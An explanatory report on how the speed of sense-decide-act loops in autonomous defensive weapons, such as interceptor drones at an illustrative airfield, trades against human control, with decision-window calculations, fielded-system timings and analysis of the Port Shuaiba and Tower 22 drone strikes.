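# Sense-decide-act loops in autonomous defensive weapons, and how their speed trades against human control

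## What a sense-decide-act loop is and where people stand in it

A sense-decide-act loop is the repeating cycle in which a machine takes in sensor data, chooses a response and carries it out. A robot vacuum cleaner runs one. An autonomous defensive weapon runs one with force at the end of it: the system senses an object, decides whether the object is an attack, acts against it and starts again. Warships have carried guns that work this way for decades. The newer form is the interceptor drone, which a defender launches singly or in groups to bring down other drones. ("Interceptor" covers missiles too: anything that a defender sends up to stop an incoming weapon.)

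Designers build sense-decide-act loops for speed, which also makes them hard to control. An attack can unfold faster than a person can follow it, so reserving time for human checking leaves less time to stop the attack, while cutting that time makes a mistaken shot harder to catch. Whoever specifies or reviews such a defence has to decide how much time to allow for checking, and the answer is rarely the same for every step of the loop.

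### One drone, one cycle

The running example is an invented airfield with a radar, several cameras, one operator on duty and twenty interceptor drones in launch boxes. All its numbers in this report are illustrative. A small drone approaches from the east.

The radar detects an echo that does not look like weather or birds. Software links this echo to the next ones and opens a track, the system's running record of one object's position, speed and presumed identity. To identify the object, the software compares its speed and shape with stored patterns, and the airfield sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. No reply comes. A person or a machine must now decide whether to fire, with which interceptor, and whether to wait for a better look. The decision must fall within the decision window, the time between the track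 forming and the last useful moment to launch. An interceptor launches and steers towards the drone, and the sensors then check the result. If the drone is still flying, the cycle runs again. If it is falling in pieces, the pieces may show up as new objects.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) finds the same three capabilities (sense, decide, act) in every autonomous physical system, however sophisticated it is and whoever supervises it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose definition SIPRI reproduces, identifies selecting a target (which includes detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it as a weapon's two "critical functions". SIPRI prefers to consider autonomy one function at a time, because autonomous navigation raises few objections and autonomous targeting raises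 many. That seems right for the airfield, where few people would object to an interceptor that finds its own way round a hangar. The dispute is over who or what fills in "presumed identity", and what happens when the entry is wrong.

The deciding part can be very simple. In SIPRI's example, a landmine follows one if-then rule: if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms, it detonates. Slightly more complex reactive systems keep a model of their surroundings but still map each situation to a fixed response. Deliberative systems weigh the likely consequences of several actions against a goal, as a long-range air-to-air missile does when it works out an efficient route to its target. The airfield might well use both, with a fixed rule for permission to launch and a deliberative planner for choosing the interceptor. Keeping the permission rule simple lets a reviewer check and challenge it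 line by line, but it does not correct sensing errors. SIPRI also cites work by Szegedy and colleagues showing that a change too small for the eye to notice can make software label a picture of a lion as a library, so how alike two things look to a person is a poor guide to whether such software will confuse them.

### Boyd's loop and the robot's

Soldiers tend to draw the cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and later a military theorist. It adds orientation to the engineers' cycle, and this step is central to Boyd's idea. To orient is to interpret a situation, for example by working out what an object is, why it is there and what the other side is trying to do. Heritage, culture, past experience and unfolding events all influence that interpretation. In slides reproduced on Slightly East of New (2026), a website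 about his work, Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, German for the centre of gravity, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act.

A control cycle has only a limited version of that. The airfield's software can establish that the object is small, slow, inbound and silent. The operator may also know that an engineer unit across the valley lost the radio link to one of its own drones ten minutes ago. If nobody has entered that fact, the software cannot work it out.

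Early robots made mistakes when their picture of the world was outdated or incomplete. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the dominant design of the mid-1980s, in which sensors fed a world model, a planner made a plan from it, and the robot executed the plan. Information flowed only in that direction. The world could change while the planner was still working, or one step could go wrong and the robot would carry out the remaining steps even though they no longer fit the situation. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the scientist who has to chase the robot to reach its emergency stop button. Designs that stored almost nothing and reacted directly to their sensors were much faster, but they could miss an obstacle and drive into it when a sonar pulse bounced away at an angle.

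The compromise that became standard has a fast control layer at the bottom, a slow planning layer at the top and a middle layer that chooses which behaviour runs. Gat also wants anything the fast layer remembers to expire after a fixed time, so that an error cannot last. A radar track is this kind of memory. If the radar loses the drone behind a hill and finds a light aircraft on the far side, the track may still label the object as a drone.

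### Does the faster side win?

In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, an edition of his 1987 briefing slides, Boyd (2018) advises operating "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better yet, getting inside their loop. He reasoned that opponents who cannot form a picture that matches what is happening to them fall into confusion and disorder. One of his examples was the American F-86 fighter against the MiG-15 in the Korean War. INFORMS (2010), the operations-research society, remarks that people often reduce this to "the shorter OODA loop always wins".

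The purest version is "hyperwar", a word the retired US general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain used in 2017 for conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the loop and responses are close to instantaneous. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* concludes that whoever reaches the best decisions first wins, though that depends heavily on what "best" means.

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that quicker decisions are not necessarily better. A side can race through its loop so fast that it loses touch with the opponent and misses the best moment to act. He also doubts that a model of one pilot against another scales up to many people working at different paces. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a hypothetical contest in which the side with the inherently slower loop holds the initiative because it has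 the better orientation. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, says the popular four-box diagram leaves out most of what Boyd meant, and warns that people under stress and time pressure tend to hand their judgement over to the machine, which is known as automation bias. Designers ought to worry most about the failure described by Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, in which a system is so heavily optimised that it cannot recognise or interpret an unexpected event but keeps recommending decisions rapidly.

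These claims rest more on argument than on evidence, and few of them concern air defence. The closest test is a 2020 RAND wargame, cited by Daniels, in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation and the machines were poor at responding to de-escalatory signals as people might. Johnson and Simpson's group mostly discuss strategic command, where almost everything depends on orientation. Stopping one drone over one airfield is a narrower task, closer to the constrained setting in which even Daniels finds Boyd's model appealing.

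But Boyd's own reason for speed doesn't apply at the airfield either, because a drone on a programmed course has no picture of the fight that the defence could disrupt. The defence has to act before a deadline. Once it can do that comfortably, more speed helps mainly against a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one. Against a lone drone, the operator does better to use any spare seconds for a second look. The part of the objection that still holds is that a faster loop fires the wrong shot sooner if the presumed identity is wrong.

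### In, on and out of the loop

Debate about where people belong in the loop mostly uses three labels. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with no human input or intervention. Official definitions do not always match these labels. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive, which SIPRI quotes, counts a weapon as autonomous if it needs nothing more from its operator, after being switched on, to choose targets and attack them. On its face, that includes systems with a human on the loop.

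The term "in the loop" covers operators who differ greatly in what they know, how long they have to decide and what they can still change. At the airfield (illustrative numbers again), one operator sees a red symbol marked "hostile" and has three seconds to press "approve". Another has forty seconds, a camera picture, a list of expected flights and a telephone to the tower.

A US delegation made much the same point at international talks on autonomous weapons. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes its statement that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little if any judgement over the use of force. The delegation also argued that automation can itself be a way of carrying out human judgement. This view suits a country developing such weapons, but it is not wrong. An officer who spends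 a morning deciding where the airfield's interceptors may fly has probably exercised more judgement than the operator with the red symbol.

The line between weapons that fire by themselves and software that advises people is just as unclear. SIPRI notes that a false identification can lead directly to lethal action in an autonomous weapon, whereas with a decision-support system it causes harm only if people act on it. People with three seconds to decide and no second source of information probably will. Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003 even though crews were at their consoles.

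A supervisor on the loop can stop a wrong engagement only if they can see that it is wrong and their order takes effect in time. That depends partly on whether they can recall an interceptor in flight or only hold back the next one. The extent of an operator's control can also change during a mission, as SIPRI points out, so two or three of the labels may fit the same system at different times.

### Why defence came first

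Early autonomous weapons were mainly air defences such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx, which fire at incoming projectiles, and they raised comparatively few legal and ethical concerns, according to *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a briefing from the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Part of the reason is that, except for landmines, designers first aimed autonomous targeting at objects in the air and at sea, which are generally less complex domains, as *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, notes.

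Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. According to the American Security Project, in its autonomous mode it selects targets with radar, analyses the threat they pose and fires independently, within predefined parameters and with a person able to intervene or abort. The crew make their main decision earlier, when they switch that mode on. This is tolerable because a missile closing on a ship over open water is hard to mistake for anything else, nobody is aboard it, and there may be no time to consult anyone. According to SIPRI, simple if-then rules succeed only where sensors can observe the whole environment. The sea around a warship comes closer to that than most places do.

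Conditions at an airfield are very different from those in which ship guns operate. Small drones fly slowly and resemble birds, hobby aircraft and the defender's own interceptors. Friendly aircraft take off and land through the same air, and people live under the approach path. Even a perfect safety record for ship guns would therefore be weak evidence that the same arrangement is safe at an airfield.

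### Swarms, constrained loops and shots nobody meant

A defensive swarm is a group of robots that share information and divide among themselves the work of stopping an attack. Twenty interceptors form a swarm if they decide among themselves which one takes which attacker, but not if each is steered by its own pilot. Such coordination is useful when many attackers arrive at once. American Security Project classifies an offensive swarm, the US LOCUST system, as "out of the loop" and notes that operators can find such swarms hard to control directly. But with a defensive swarm, a person can still decide whether an attack is under way and leave only the assignment of targets to the robots.

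A constrained loop is a sense-decide-act loop that may use force only within limits people set beforehand. For example, it might be allowed to fire only at unmanned aircraft, inside a certain area, for the next two hours. This is a form of pre-authorisation, in which a person approves in advance the conditions under which the system may fire, not each target. It puts a fast machine cycle inside a slow human one, which is consistent with both of the traditions above. Gat's control layer runs beneath a planner, and Boyd, in a passage that Johnson quotes, held that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must work within the slower rhythm of the higher ones. Firlej and Taeihagh report a similar rule in the 2012 US directive: a weapon that cannot complete an engagement consistently with its operators' intentions should seek more human input or break off.

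A major advantage of limits is that they hold whether or not the supervisor is paying attention. But the system checks most of them against the track, which is its own record of the object. A limit of "unmanned aircraft only" does not protect a light aeroplane if the software has already classified it as a drone.

Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. An unintended engagement is any use of force that the commander or operator did not mean to authorise, including fratricide. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, covers the Patriot fratricides and three airliners that air defences shot down: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. The airliners were civilian, so shooting them down was not fratricide. The captain of an American warship gave permission to fire on Iran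 Air 655, but the engagement was still unintended because he meant to authorise a shot at a hostile fighter. At the airfield, the term would also cover a launch after the order to hold fire, or an interceptor that follows its target across the boundary and strikes it over a village. An acceptance test that counted only fratricides would pass a system that did both.

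## Working out how much time there is to decide

An operator can catch a mistaken engagement only if there are seconds left in which to look at it. A handful of distances and speeds determine how many, so a reviewer can work out the answer on paper before anyone buys a radar:

**decision window = (detection range − keep-out range) / attacker speed − keep-out range / interceptor speed − time to form a track**

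The keep-out range is the closest distance at which an interception is acceptable. The total time available to the defence is the distance between the point of detection and the keep-out range, divided by the attacker's speed. The software takes part of that time to turn echoes into a track, and the interceptor takes another part to fly out to the keep-out range. The time left over is the decision window. If the window is negative, the interceptor will arrive too late however quickly anyone decides.

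### Thirty drones at once

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 30 drones fly at the airfield together at 50 m/s (180 km/h). The radar detects them at 5 km, and the defence must stop them before they come within 1 km. The drones cover the 4 km in between in 80 s. Forming a track takes 10 s, and an interceptor flying at 80 m/s takes 12.5 s to reach the 1 km range, which leaves 57.5 s to decide.

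If the operator needs 8 s to check a target and approve or refuse it, they can review seven of the 30 drones. The defence has to fire on each of the other 23 without review or let it through, unless the operator approves them as a group.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change (illustrative) | Decision window | Targets one operator reviews, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
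| None | 57.5 s | 7 |
| Detection at 2.5 km | 7.5 s | 0 |
| Detection at 10 km | 157.5 s | 19 |
| Attackers at 150 m/s | 4.2 s | 0 |
| Interceptors at 160 m/s | 63.8 s | 7 |
| Track formed in 5 s | 62.5 s | 7 |
| Keep-out range of 0.5 km | 73.8 s | 9 |
| Keep-out range of 1.5 km | 41.3 s | 5 |

The time to decide depends mostly on detection range and attacker speed. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds 20 s against drones flying at 50 m/s. Tripling the drones' speed, roughly the step from a propeller to a jet engine, cuts the decision time to about a fourteenth, because tracking and interceptor flight still take 22.5 s. Doubling the interceptors' speed adds only about 6 s, which is not enough for another review. If the aim is to give the operator time, a better radar is usually a better purchase than faster interceptors.

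Moving the keep-out range outwards reduces the time to decide in two ways, because the attackers reach it sooner and the interceptors take longer to get there. If a commander wants wreckage to fall half a kilometre further from the runway, there is time for two fewer reviews.

Much of the operator's difficulty comes from the drones arriving together. If the same 30 came in single file, a little over 6 s apart, one operator could just about review them all, because each drone's deadline would be later than the last. The drones would then be only about 315 m apart, so an attacker does not need very precise timing to saturate the defence.

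### Buying time with sensors and people

If the drones are detected 5 km away, five operators can review all 30, while four can review only 28. At 10 km, two operators are enough. For one operator to review them all, the drones would have to be detected about 14 km away.

Extra operators do not help when the window is shorter than one review. With detection at 2.5 km, no operator would finish a review, and the same is true against the 150 m/s attackers. Detecting those attackers about 600 m farther out would lengthen the window to 8 s, long enough for each operator to complete one review. If detection comes too close to the airfield, there is no time for either a human or a machine to decide. This happens at about 2.1 km or less for attackers moving at 50 m/s, and at about 4.4 km or less for those at 150 m/s.

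These calculations overstate the benefit of both purchases. They assume that five operators never pick up the same track and that each keeps up an 8 s pace under attack, although there are limits on how much one person can supervise. A forward radar 5 km to the east doubles the detection range only for drones from the east, so an attack from the west leaves no more time to decide than before. A more sensitive radar will also probably open more tracks on birds. If six flocks appear among the 30 drones, the operator may spend most of the seven reviews on them.

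### What the formula leaves out

The airfield has 20 interceptors. If 30 drones attack and each interceptor can stop only one, at least 10 drones will get through even if every shot hits, however long the window is, unless another weapon helps.

Interceptors can also miss. If the commander wants a second one to be able to reach the drone at 1 km, and the sensors need 5 s to establish that the first has missed, the first interception has to happen at nearly 1.9 km. That cuts the window from 57.5 s to about 29 s and the number of reviews from seven to three. Allowing for a second shot makes the defence more reliable, but with fewer reviews it is also more likely to hit something it shouldn't.

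Pandey and Muniraj (2026) treat capacity more fully in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*. They derive an upper limit on the average time a defence needs to neutralise a swarm, separating the delay before detection from the time defenders then spend neutralising the attackers. This second period depends on how many defenders can act in parallel and how probable a capture is, neither of which appears in the airfield's formula.

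The formula also assumes that every interceptor launches immediately, already at full speed, and flies in a straight line from the centre of the airfield. These assumptions can make the calculated flight times too short. *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense*, a National Academies study (2001), lists an average speed of 350 m/s for the Sea Sparrow, a ship's defensive missile, and flight times of 6 to 25 s for interceptions at 1.5 to 6.5 km. Dividing those distances by that speed gives only about 4 to 19 s. A specifier should ask for flight times to given ranges rather than calculate them from a speed on a data sheet.

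Starting positions matter as well. *Minimum-Time Interceptor Selection and Obstacle-Avoiding Path Planning for Heterogeneous UAVs* (2026) describes an invented case in which an aircraft flies towards Dhaka at 650 km/h. Four drones could respond, each with its own position, speed, turning radius and launch delay, and three closed areas lie in the way. The best-placed drone meets the intruder in 8.9 minutes, and each of the others would need at least 13.6 minutes. The program took 81.6 s to prove that this drone was the right choice, down from 347.4 s when it checked every possibility. Even 81.6 s is longer than the airfield's whole window, so the airfield would have to prepare its assignments beforehand or settle for ones that are good enough.

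Some weapons need time to take effect after they reach the target. In a simulation reported in *A Multi-physics Simulation Framework for High-power Microwave Counter-unmanned Aerial System Design* (2026), a continuous microwave beam had to stay on a drone for about 1.5 s at 20 m and about 6 s at 40 m. For such a weapon, the formula needs a term for this time, multiplied by the number of targets if the beam can only hit one at a time.

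In the same simulation, a calculation with one fixed value for each input overestimated the chance of a kill by about 60%, compared with runs that varied the inputs at random. To be 90% sure of a kill at a given range, a designer had to add a margin of 5 to 8 decibels, or roughly three to six times the power. The 60% figure applies to that microwave weapon, not to interceptors, but the airfield's formula has the same weakness. Suppose the radar detects half of all attacks at 10 km and the other half, in rain or behind the hill, at 2.5 km. The average window is then a comfortable 82.5 s, but in half of the attacks the operator has only 7.5 s, which is too short to review anything. It is safer to specify the window for bad conditions and state how often it may fall short.

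### How long fielded defences take

Published reaction times are hard to compare because they have different start and end points, and because few come from tests that outsiders can inspect.

Some of the best figures on decision time come from warships that Houthi forces in Yemen attacked with anti-ship ballistic missiles. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes the ship's commander, Jeremy Robertson. His crew had to establish that the missile was inbound and within reach, decide how to engage it and make sure nobody was out on deck. "From start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds," he told reporters. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the captain of another destroyer, the USS Mason, told CBS that his crew could see a missile one to two minutes out and that he had 9 to 15 s to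 choose what to do. His own decision therefore took up at most a quarter of the warning time, and perhaps much less. These figures come from what commanders told journalists rather than from ships' logs, but they describe combat and the two accounts agree.

Ship guns engage targets at closer range. In the same broadcast, CBS reported that an American destroyer had used its close-in gun on a cruise missile a mile away. If that missile flew at 300 m/s (an assumption, since CBS gave no speed), about 5 s remained. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), the US Navy's own account, describes such guns as built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times" but gives no response time. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, gives an estimate for the Dutch Goalkeeper, which can supposedly handle two missiles flying just above the waves and two more 5 s later. SIPRI reports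 6 s from detection to launch for the British Rapier missile system, but this figure is also closer to an estimate, since it comes from a trade website and not from a trial.

Longer-range missile defence leaves more time to decide. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a course presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides a Patriot engagement into about 20 s for detection, 10 to 60 s for an officer to verify and identify the target, and 20 s to choose a launcher and load the data. The total is 50 to 100 s, while the Iraqi missiles flew for three to seven minutes. Almost all the variation comes from the identification step. If the airfield's operator needed 10 to 60 s per target instead of 8, they could complete five reviews at best and none at worst, instead of seven. The Patriot fratricides of 2003 also suggest that crews do not always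 use the time they nominally have.

Systems that protect a single vehicle are at the other extreme. Trophy, an Israeli system that the US Army fits to Abrams tanks, detects an incoming rocket or missile and destroys it just before it hits. According to the website Military Machine, Trophy responds in under 100 milliseconds and can stop weapons fired from 10 to 15 m away. Nobody could approve a shot in that time, but both figures are unverified, and together they leave little margin, since a rocket needs to fly at only 100 m/s to cover 10 m in 100 milliseconds.

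The official tests measured how well Trophy intercepts threats rather than how fast it reacts. According to *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley*, by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), the Army fired 39 inert and live threats at a working tank, some of them amid clutter, gunfire and nearby vehicles, and Trophy intercepted most of them. In a later assessment, DOT&E called the system effective "with exceptions for certain range conditions and engagement profiles". The details are classified, and neither public summary gives a reaction time. There is therefore decent evidence that Trophy usually works but poor evidence for the famous 100-millisecond figure. A rival system, Iron Fist, went through so many software and calibration changes during its 2022 tests that DOT&E declined to judge its effectiveness.

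Less information is available for rocket defence. The American land-based system, Centurion C-RAM, is adapted from the Phalanx ship gun, and Kunstmann gives no reaction time for that version either. SIPRI notes that the ship gun can also engage surface craft, while the land version can engage only incoming projectiles in the air, apparently because a wrong shot on land is more likely to hurt someone. This difference matters more to an airfield than a few tenths of a second would. Israel's Iron Dome can cover a whole city or a stretch of border, which should give it more distance to work with than a gun that guards one base.

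A 2022 overview in the trade magazine European Security & Defence repeats Rohde & Schwarz's claim that its ARDRONIS sensor can detect a small commercial drone from up to 5 km, the same as the airfield's figure. But ARDRONIS works by picking up radio signals between a drone and its controller, so it can't detect a drone that flies a programmed route without transmitting. The magazine warns that radar and cameras have trouble with small, slow, low-flying targets, especially far away. It also reports that D-Fend's system can take over a hostile drone's controls in "only a few seconds", but this too depends on a radio link that the attacker may not use.

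By late 2026 the most detailed timing for a chain of counter-drone sensors came from a simulation, *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026). With no time allowed for human approval, the simulated defence took an average of 12.2 s over 20 runs to gather enough agreeing evidence and start a mission. It spent nearly all of that time waiting for more sensors to detect the intruder. A radio sensor did so 6.8 s after the microphones, and radar 10.9 s after them. Target processing took under a millisecond, so a faster computer would have saved almost no time. The result also makes the airfield's 10 s for a track look reasonable, though tracking could easily take longer at a field full of birds and aircraft than in a simulation.

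When the experimenters removed the microphones, the measured delay fell from 12.2 s to 5.4 s because timing started later, at the first radio detection. The time from that detection to a candidate target stayed at 4.3 s, so the defence was no faster. Anyone comparing two suppliers' reaction times needs to know what started the timing in each case, because a system with worse sensors can have a shorter measured reaction time.

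### Port Shuaiba

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding more than 30. Army investigators, whose findings were reported in December, found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone and that no alarm sounded before the impact, according to the Associated Press account in The Straits Times, *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

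The soldiers had been in their bunkers since an alarm at 7 am. The all-clear came over the loudspeakers at about 9.38, and the soldiers took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone came through the command post's roof just before 10. Survivors told investigators they heard a "unique sound" for about 10 s before the strike, according to the ABC News text in KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*.

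An unnamed US official identified the weapon as a jet-powered Shahed, according to Arab News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* source who added that it dived vertically. Jet Shaheds are faster than the propeller type that American troops usually met, and the dive made it hard to tell where the drone had come from, according to Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6 servicemen*. The speed or the dive might help explain the failure, but the public accounts do not establish a cause. Military briefers told the families that the technology was "undetectable" at the time, a claim that deserves some caution because it would help excuse the failure.

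Soldiers who were at Port Shuaiba disagree with the Army about the port's defences. The investigators wrote that all US bases in Kuwait had "layered defence capabilities", and UA.News' *U.S. military personnel did not notice the Shahed drone* relays the *Post*'s report that several anti-drone systems were at the site. One soldier told the investigators that he knew of no air defence there. Another told CBS News that the post's ability to defend itself against drones was "none". The Associated Press had earlier reported that the port's only American air defence was a Patriot battery near another base, poorly suited to shooting down drones. If the soldiers are right, Port Shuaiba is more an example of missing sensors than of failed ones.

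The decision window is the same whichever account is right. Until an attacker is detected, there is no track to identify, approve or fire at. Even if a microphone had caught the sound at its first moment, the airfield needs 10 s just to form a track, and the interceptor would still have been in its box. A News also relays a report in *The Atlantic* that Pentagon leaders had turned down repeated recommendations to send Ukrainian interceptor drones to bases in the region. Those drones might well have saved lives elsewhere. At Port Shuaiba they would have needed sensors that could detect the attacker, and a faster decision or an automatic launch would have saved nobody.

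In January 2024 a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. According to the Army's investigation, as reported by Stars and Stripes (2025), an unknown object had appeared on radar about four minutes before the impact. The watch team was following a friendly drone as it came in to land, and nobody assessed the unknown object or told the people sleeping at the base to take cover. The outpost's radars could not classify whether an object was a drone, and it had only electronic jamming to use against one. Automation further along the loop could have helped even without a weapon, because software that sounded the alarm for any unidentified inbound object would have given people minutes to reach a bunker.

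Officials first thought the drone that hit Tower 22 probably went undetected because it flew low, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*. Only the full investigation found the object on the screen. The Port Shuaiba finding is less likely to be reversed in this way because it comes from a completed investigation, but the Army has blacked out much of the report. Whoever specifies the airfield's defence should require it to keep the raw sensor recordings, so that investigators can later distinguish a drone that no sensor detected from one that was detected but that nobody looked at.

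## Choosing which decisions a person keeps

One operator with 57.5 s and 30 drones can't make every decision in the loop, so whoever specifies the defence has to choose which decisions to leave to the machine. A good test is whether a mistake can still be undone. If the radar searches the wrong patch of sky, it can search another. Software can correct the label on a track or give an interceptor a different target. An interceptor drone sent out unnecessarily can usually fly home, but the damage can't be undone once it hits something.

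An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that reversible and irreversible actions need different rules, and that requiring a human in the loop for every action wrongly treats them the same. For example, letting software repair a weakness in an isolated computer system is a different decision from letting it choose targets for lethal strikes. At the airfield, this means automating the searching, tracking, assigning and moving into position, and leaving the decision to destroy to the operator.

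### Automating the steps before the shot

The operator may spend much of the 8 s per target on tasks other than judgement. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that half of it goes on pointing a camera at the drone and looking for it in the list of expected flights. Software can do both before the operator opens the track. The operator then needs only 4 s to judge the evidence, and can review 14 of the 30 drones instead of seven. The airfield would need three operators to review the whole attack, down from five.

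Interceptors can also launch before anyone has approved a strike. If they launch as soon as the tracks form and wait near the 1 km line, the operator's deadline moves from the last useful moment to launch to the last useful moment to strike. If that is, say, 3 s before the drones reach the line, the operator has 67 s to decide, a gain of 9.5 s. This allows only one more 8 s review, but the same gain matters far more when time is short. With detection at 2.5 km, the time to decide rises from 7.5 s to 17 s, enough for two reviews instead of none. With the original detection range but attackers at 150 m/s, it rises from 4.2 s to 13.7 s, enough for one.

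Launching before a person has approved the strike works only with interceptors that can wait and turn back. If a missile can do neither, its launch is irreversible. Anyone writing requirements for an interceptor should ask how late in flight it can be recalled and where it will come down if its battery runs out.

Some steps are reversible in principle but not in the time available. If decoys draw the interceptors out to the eastern side of the 1 km line, they need 25 s to cross to the western side at 80 m/s. With 20 interceptors against 30 drones, the software that assigns the interceptors also determines which ten drones get through. A person should set the priorities beforehand, such as protecting the barracks before an empty hangar, because nobody will have time to do so during the attack.

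### Four ways to authorise a shot

The table compares four arrangements for the original 57.5 s window and 8 s reviews.

| Arrangement (illustrative times) | Time needed for 30 drones | What the person judges | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | 240 s | Whether this object is an attacker | That drone gets through |
| Approval of a group | 20 s (assumed) | Whether these objects form one attack | The whole group gets through |
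| Veto | About 1.9 s of attention per drone | Whether any of the shots looks wrong | The system fires |
| Pre-authorisation | None during the attack | Whether it is safe to fire under these conditions | The system fires |

Approving each target takes more than four times as long as the window lasts, so at least 13 of the 20 interceptors have not launched when it closes. This arrangement is the most likely to save a single friendly aircraft, because the operator looks at each object separately. The operator will still miss a misidentification that they have no independent way to spot. The main failure of this arrangement is that it lets most of the attack through.

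Approving a group leaves 37.5 s to spare. The operator judges a pattern of 30 objects that appeared together, at the same speed and from the same direction, when nobody expected a flight. That can be easier than judging one object, since a single silent drone might be a friendly one with a broken radio, but 30 of them almost certainly are not. But a friendly drone flying home alongside the attackers may end up in the group, and the approval then covers it too. The operator has time left for four individual reviews and should spend them on the tracks that fit the group worst.

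A group approval should apply to a fixed list of tracks. If the software can add tracks after approval, the operator has approved a description of a target, which is much closer to pre-authorisation. The assumed 20 s wouldn't grow much with the size of the attack, so group approval suits large attacks, but it also makes it easy for an operator to approve far more tracks than anyone has looked at. It requires detecting drones about 3.1 km away if they fly at 50 m/s, or about 7.4 km away if they fly at 150 m/s.

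With a veto, the 1.9 s per drone is the window divided by 30. A supervisor would watch the whole picture for something odd rather than divide attention evenly, and any mistake that looks ordinary would get through. Even 1.9 s is available only if every interceptor waits until the last useful moment to launch. If the commander wants time for a second shot, the window shrinks to about 29 s and the attention per drone to just under a second. A system that fires as soon as a track forms gives the supervisor no time before launch, so a supplier who offers "human supervision" should state how long the system holds each shot.

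Pre-authorisation gives the person hours instead of seconds to decide. A commander can read the flight schedule, telephone neighbouring units and check where the villages are. But the commander judges a type of situation, so the weapon can still attack an object that meets every condition but should not be a target. For example, a drone lost by engineers across the valley is unmanned, silent and inbound, and it may well arrive inside the permitted area during the permitted hours.

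White (2026), of the US Army War College, expects commanders to increasingly set limits beforehand instead of choosing between options in the moment, which he calls putting "humans-before-the-loop". The Cipher Brief article assigns more responsibility to the developers, testers and commanders who decided what the system could do, because an operator who cannot check a decision did not really make it. The airfield would need a named person to sign the conditions, preferably someone who knows what will be flying that day.

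For the airfield, individual approval is best for up to seven drones at once, and group approval for more than that. When the radar detects 30 drones at 2.5 km, the remaining 7.5 s is too short for either group approval or a useful veto. A veto would give the supervisor a quarter of a second per drone, which in practice is the same as pre-authorisation.

### Switching between arrangements

An airfield that uses more than one of these arrangements needs rules for switching between them, and the hardware may not enforce any. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can run fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

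The weapon can safely switch itself to a more restrictive mode at any time, but only a person should be able to switch it to a less restrictive one. Otherwise, an enemy who can create false tracks could also put the weapon into its least restrictive mode, perhaps while a friendly aircraft is returning. White warns that enemies may feed false signals into sensors to provoke a predictable automatic response, and he wants the automatic response to uncertainty to be restraint.

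The number of tracks can justify switching if it exceeds what the operator can review before the tracks' deadlines. At the airfield, that means eight or more tracks in one window. Two different kinds of sensor should confirm the count, so that 30 false echoes on one radar are not enough to justify switching.

White proposes a different control, based on the confidence score that software attaches to its own prediction. Commanders would demand near-certainty in a tense crisis short of war and accept less in fast defensive fighting, where survival depends on speed. But the chance of an error grows with the number of targets. Suppose the scores are accurate, the errors are independent and each of 30 targets only just reaches the threshold. At 99% confidence, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them is not an attacker. At 95%, the chance is 79%. White's rule would also lower the threshold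 when the sky is most crowded with wreckage, interceptors and returning friendly aircraft. And the scores may be inaccurate, since White warns that models trained on past data do not account for events unlike any in that data.

Switching from individual to group approval also uses part of the window. If the duty commander takes 15 s to agree and the operator then takes 20 s to approve the group, 22.5 s are left. If the commander does not answer the telephone, the airfield stays with individual approval and most of the drones get through. It seems sensible to let the operator make this switch without the commander's agreement, and to reserve pre-authorisation for the commander, who should decide on it before any attack begins.

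Returning to the slower arrangement has had less attention, and White describes no procedure for it. The simplest procedure is a time limit, for the same reason that Gat wanted a robot's stored information to expire. The faster arrangement might last 90 s, slightly longer than the attackers need to cover the 4 km, and then end unless a person renews it. It should end sooner if a sensor fails or a friendly aircraft reports that it is inbound.

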